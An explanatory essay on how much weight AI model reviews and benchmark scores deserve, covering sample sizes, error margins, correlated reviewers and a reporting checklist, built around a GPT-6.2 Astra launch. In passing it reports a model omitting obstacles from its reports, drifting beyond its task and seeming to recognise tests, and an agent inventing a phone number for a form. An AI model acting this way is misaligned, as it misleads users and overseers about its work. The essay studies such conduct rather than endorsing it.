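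The test has no bearing on the unproductive loops or the slower compiler. It looks for nearly the reverse of what happened in Browne's blocked run, where Astra reported an obstacle that did not matter. The two faults may still have the same cause, since in both cases Astra misjudged what the user needed to hear.

The test also weakens Sottiaux's explanation. OpenAI published the system card on launch day to describe the models it was releasing. If OpenAI tested the final version, the late changes had not brought the rate down to the old model's level. If it tested an earlier version, the released model's rate might be higher or lower than 22.28%.

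According to OpenAI's summary of the card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it knows it is being tested would leave out obstacles more often in ordinary use than in the test, but the summary does not show that this happened here.

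Artificial Analysis found a similar weakness in Sol. Sol scored 14 points lower than the previous version on a test of answering questions about software because it was more likely to omit key facts. That result is for the cheaper model and a different kind of task, but it comes from outside OpenAI.

### Reactions after the release

On the night of the launch, Willison described the buzz about the new models as mixed and said he had seen a few complaints that Astra communicated confusingly. By 27 November, after ten days of general use, Mowshowitz concluded that feedback on Astra had been mostly negative. He described the model as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, saying it could solve extremely hard problems and then have great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

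Mowshowitz still considered Astra highly useful for people who could set up a job so that it needed little judgement, or who had learned how to get the best out of the model. He also found that it often drifted beyond its assigned task. The early testers had described a similar mix of brilliant solutions and poor judgement.

The later users had the released model, so an outdated preview cannot explain their complaints. This is the best evidence that the early testers had noticed a problem that persisted after the preview. It would be stronger if the two groups had formed their opinions independently. Browne's and Shumer's verdicts spread on the first day, and someone who has just read that a model is hopeless at explaining itself is more likely to notice muddled paragraphs. Mowshowitz also gathered reactions from people who chose to post them, who are not a representative sample of Astra's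 users. He had already judged GPT-6 Astra to be badly aligned.

Mowshowitz reported that Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%. It also took first place on TasteVal, which is meant to measure a model's taste in designing experiments. However, he warned that some of the answers might have leaked and that the writer Gwern had found serious problems with the test.

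One of these results suggests a possible reason for Browne's blocked run other than stupidity. On GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, four times Fable 5.2's 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. A hospital would want a model to ask before it sends out a patient's records. Browne may have met the same habit in a setting where it was useless, but one blocked run is too little to show a connection.

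The later reactions support the early testers' descriptions better than their verdicts. People kept complaining that Astra misunderstood them, and OpenAI's test had found that the model often left obstacles out of its reports. "Basically unusable" was too strong for a model that made Willison's video from a short list of instructions. The reactions from Mowshowitz's readers are weak evidence that Astra was the worst release in OpenAI's history, because the readers were comparing it mainly with models available in November 2026, including Fable 5.2, rather than with all of OpenAI's earlier releases.

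## How much weight a review deserves

Theo Browne called GPT-6.2 Astra OpenAI's worst release ever and quoted the absurd question that had stopped its work. The quotation is enough to prove that Astra output the question, but no one could establish that ranking from using a single preview.

Reviewers make four types of claim: that a model does something, that it does so at a certain rate, that it beats another model for a particular use, and that it cannot do something. Each type needs different evidence.

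### Showing that something happens

One well-documented case is enough to show that a model can behave in a certain way. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw, to make a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy and submitted Apple's forms. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of login details the researchers had given it.

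This one run proves that an agent could do nearly all of the job. The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number to fill in a form. We can't tell from one run how often either would happen again, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that a single success may reveal little about a typical attempt.

The logs let other people check who did what. Without them, a reader has to trust that the researchers did not do the hard parts themselves and that the agent made up the phone number.

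### Estimating how often it happens

To estimate a model's failure rate, a reviewer has to count the attempts. Suppose a model completes 20 independent tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^20, which is 5% when p is 13.9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the reviewer can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

The formula for this upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of tasks. With 100 clean tasks, the limit falls to about 3%. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small medical trials, in which a fairly common side effect may not appear at all. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

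Small samples can rule out high failure rates. GPT-5 failed about 25% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified. A reviewer who saw it complete 11 of their own tasks in a row could conclude, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate on similar tasks was below 25%.

The tasks have to differ from each other. Running one prompt 20 times shows how consistent a model is on that prompt but little about any other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through an example in which a model's chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%. By its formulas, the average score from four prompts run five times each would then have more than twice the variance of the average from 20 prompts run once each.

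Benchmarks give more precise estimates than reviews because they have more tasks. When each task is passed or failed, the standard error of a score s on n tasks is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. A score of 75% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a margin of about 3.8 points either way. GPT-5's lead of 0.4 points over Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark is far too small to show that it was better at repairing code.

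That formula fails for very small tests. For 20 successes out of 20, it gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never fail. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) offers software that picks better methods for small tests and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo also cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

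### What the margin leaves out

A margin of 3.8 points describes how much the score might change with a different set of similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population. Someone choosing a model usually cares about the wider population, since their own work isn't in the benchmark.

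The margin is also accurate only if the tasks are unrelated, but a model that handles one software project's code well may solve many of the SWE-bench tasks drawn from that project. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

The margin of error doesn't include errors from the harness, contamination or grading, and adding tasks doesn't remove them. A score of 75% on 5,000 tasks would have a margin of 1.2 points, but it would still mismeasure the model if the harness was bad. The best ARC-AGI-3 score of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, differed by 37 points between two harnesses, about ten times the margin for 500 tasks.

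*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published benchmark results. When several organisations reported comparable results, their figures differed by more than 5% about half the time. Chance probably explains some of these differences, and unreported differences in setup could explain many others.

A biased grader can also make a false result look certain. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, an AI grader had "substantial agreement" with human raters, a level researchers often accept, but still produced a highly significant difference that did not exist. Arawjo recommends a method called prediction-powered inference, in which people also grade a small sample and researchers use those grades to estimate the AI grader's bias and correct the full results.

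### Comparing two models

A fair comparison uses the same tasks for both models. Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task before averaging. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

Accounting for the correlation between two models' results can make a lead more certain, as with GPT-5's 5.8-point lead over o3 on SWE-bench Verified. If each model attempted the same 477 tasks once, treating the two scores as unrelated gives a margin of error of 5.7 points on the gap, so the lead is barely distinguishable from chance. If the results had a correlation of 0.5, an illustrative figure, the margin would shrink to about 4.0 points and the lead would be fairly secure.

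Reviewers can use the same method on a smaller scale. Suppose a reviewer runs 20 prompts on two models and picks the better answer each time without knowing which model wrote it. If the models were equally good, a split of 15 to 5 or wider would happen only about 4% of the time. A split of 14 to 6 or wider would happen about 12% of the time, which is too often to be convincing evidence that one model is better.

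The result would still apply only to that reviewer's prompts and tastes. In the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, changing only the criteria reversed which model won.

People can also disagree because they make different comparisons. When an Anthropic researcher used Claude agents to build a C compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a worse compiler than a competent engineer would write. Kapoor and colleagues explain that the enthusiasts were comparing it with earlier AI agents' work and the critics with professional software, so both groups could be right.

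### Claiming that a model can't do something

No number of failed attempts proves that a model lacks an ability. The reviewer may have chosen a poor prompt, a low reasoning effort or an unsuitable harness, or may have given up too early. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that tests can miss abilities a model does not display under default settings. It advises evaluators to experiment with ways of getting a model's best performance.

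A small number of trials matters most when people cite a review as evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model breaks into a certain type of computer network in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed, and could then honestly report that the model failed every time. The model would still be dangerous, because a criminal who tries 200 times is almost certain to get in.

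A model's refusal to do a task isn't evidence that it can't. The released version of the earlier GPT-6 Astra refuses to write exploits, but the same model wrote many of them when OpenAI tested it without its production safeguards.

Judgements about whether a model is dangerous may come to depend more on informal testing as benchmarks saturate. Kapoor and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". In their view, evaluators must therefore rely on noisier methods. With these methods, one documented success is enough to show that a dangerous ability exists, but reassurance that it doesn't takes many attempts by skilled people with good tools and a large budget.

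### How far a review should change a belief

A review can be evidence for a claim without proving it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence as how many times more probable the review is if the claim is true than if it is false.

If a reviewer praises 90% of strong models and 70% of ordinary ones (illustrative figures, like the others in this part), the likelihood ratio of that praise is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. To update on the praise, a reader multiplies their prior odds by this ratio. A reader who starts out 50% sure that a model is strong has odds of 1 to 1, which the praise raises to 1.29 to 1, or about 56%.

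The reviewer criticises 10% of strong models and 30% of ordinary ones, so the likelihood ratio of criticism is one third. Criticism therefore lowers the reader's belief that a model is strong from 50% to 25%. Out of 100 strong and 100 ordinary models, the reviewer criticises 10 strong and 30 ordinary ones, so 10 of the 40 criticised models are strong. The reviewer praises the remaining 90 strong and 70 ordinary models, so 90 of the 160 praised models are strong.

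The effect also depends on what the reader believed before. If good benchmark scores had already made the reader 80% sure the model was strong, the same criticism would reduce that to 57%. The reader could reasonably take the review seriously and still think the model was probably strong.

Readers rarely know exactly how often a reviewer praises good models and bad ones, but they can look through the reviewer's old reviews. If someone has praised each of the last ten models they tried, including several that disappointed most users, their praise for the next one means very little.

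### Criticism from invited reviewers

Reviewers with early access have reasons to be kind, but their reluctance to criticise does not automatically make the criticism they do offer more informative, even though it seems especially convincing.

Suppose a reviewer with no ties to the developer criticises 20% of strong models and 60% of ordinary ones. A reader who starts out 50% sure that a model is strong should be 67% sure after this reviewer praises it, or 25% sure after the reviewer criticises it. Now suppose that early access makes the reviewer withhold a random half of these criticisms. The rates fall to 10% and 30%, the same as in the earlier example. Criticism still lowers the reader's belief to 25%, but praise now raises it to only 56%.

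Criticism is more informative if the reviewer withholds mainly minor complaints. If the reviewer then criticises only 2% of strong models and 20% of ordinary ones, a critical review lowers the probability that the model is strong from 50% to 9%. Many invited reviewers plausibly behave this way. A tester may overlook an odd turn of phrase to stay on good terms with a company, but is less likely to overlook a model that wasted a week of their time.

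Three things can weaken the effect:

- A reviewer with a grudge may criticise strong and ordinary models equally often, so the criticism carries no information about quality.
- An audience may reward harshness. Some people had called Browne a shill for praising GPT-5, so attacking a later OpenAI model could have helped his reputation. There is no evidence that this influenced him, and he sent his criticism of GPT-6.2 Astra to OpenAI before he published it.
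- The reviewer may have used an old snapshot. Suppose half of all models that are strong at release were still ordinary during the preview. The reviewer with early access would then criticise 20% of the strong releases instead of 10%, and a critical review would lower the reader's belief only from 50% to 40%.

These objections apply much more to a reviewer's overall verdict than to a documented fault. A grudge might lead someone to call a model terrible, but it can't account for a genuine transcript of the model asking an absurd question.

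### Why five reviewers are not five witnesses

If five reviewers make unrelated mistakes, their average opinion is much more reliable than any single one. If they share their mistakes, asking more of them helps less. Statisticians describe this with an effective number of independent opinions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between their errors. Averaging n independent opinions divides the variance by n, but when the errors are correlated, the divisor shrinks to the value the formula gives. With five reviewers and an assumed correlation of 0.5, that value is 5/3, or about 1.7. Even a thousand reviewers with that correlation would be worth no more than two independent ones.

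Five favourable reviews from the reviewer type with a likelihood ratio of 1.29 would raise a belief from 50% to 78% if they were independent. Counting them as 1.7 independent reviews raises it to about 60%. The shortcut is rough, but it shows how easily similar reviews can make readers too confident.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much AI graders' errors overlap. Nine models from seven companies judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

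Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli estimates that the figure would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

People's judgments may be more independent than this. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of sentences. But early-access reviewers have more in common than randomly chosen annotators. The five developers at OpenAI's GPT-5 preview shared a host and a profession, and two of them wrote their review together. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, because nobody has measured how closely these reviewers' errors are correlated.

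Reviewers can also share errors without speaking to each other. Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled agreement between judges in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* and found that the correlation between the cues judges rely on was central. If one programmer judges a model by the games it makes from a single prompt and another by the websites it makes the same way, both may overrate it if it is good at impressive first drafts.

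A different type of reviewer therefore adds more than another similar one. For GPT-5, an accountant's review would probably have added more than a sixth developer's. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, that checked product data for online shops. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so changing the prompt added less than changing the family. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, unlike most of Kohli's panels.

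### Four of Willison's claims about GPT-5

Willison's report that GPT-5 put a price table in the wrong order is specific enough to establish that the error happened. Readers cannot calculate an error rate from it, because he did not count the tables GPT-5 got right. He quoted the follow-up request that fixed the problem but not the original request, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

His statement that GPT-5 "rarely messes up" describes a failure rate without giving a number. If he had recorded ten failures in 200 tasks, readers could have estimated a rate of 5%, give or take three points. "Rarely" might mean 2% or 10%. The statement is still useful evidence that GPT-5 worked well for an experienced programmer who chose the tasks, and two weeks of daily use would have been long enough for him to notice if a quarter of his requests had failed.

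He also never wanted to try a prompt on another model. This is a report of satisfaction rather than a comparison, since someone equally happy with o3 might have written the same about o3. A blind test with 20 of his own prompts would have been much better evidence that GPT-5 was the better model for him.

Willison reported that he had not spotted a hallucination from GPT-5. A reader who cites his remark as proof that the model never hallucinates claims more than he did.

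When a medical trial reports that it saw no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. In a model review too, thoroughness can matter as much as the number of cases. If a reviewer notices only half of a model's false statements, 20 answers with no noticed errors are compatible with an error rate as high as about 28%, not 14%.

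Willison's remark that he had noticed no hallucinations from GPT-5 provides almost no evidence that it hallucinated less than o3 or Claude 4, because he hadn't noticed any from those models recently either.

### A checklist for reviewers and readers

Most of what a reader needs takes a reviewer only a few lines to provide:

| Item | What a reviewer can publish | What a reader can ask |
|---|---|---|
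| Snapshot | The model's exact name and the dates of use | Is this the version I can get? |
| Settings | The reasoning effort and harness for each example | Do I use the same ones? |
| Prompts | The full wording, including follow-ups | Do these tasks resemble mine? |
| Attempts | The number of tasks, and of runs per task | Could luck explain the result? |
| Failures | A count of all failures, including the dull ones | Were these the only failures, or the most interesting? |
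| Transcripts | Complete logs, without private details | Do they support the reviewer's description? |
| Terms of access | Payments, gifts and restrictions | Has this reviewer criticised the company before? |
| Second look | Results from the same prompts after release | Does the reviewer still hold this view? |

The dates matter because a company can update a model, or the system that runs it, without changing the model's name. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering research, therefore asks for the date and time of each test.

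Transcripts take more effort, but they let readers find things that the reviewer missed. Kapoor and colleagues published the full logs of their App Store test for this reason. They also recommend reporting every human intervention and the total cost. In their test, the agent spent $25 on making and submitting the app and about $975 on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. A reader who saw only the total would greatly overestimate the cost of the programming.

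Developers should answer the same questions about their launch scores. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the benchmark results they collected lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or the reasoning setting. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and developers none.
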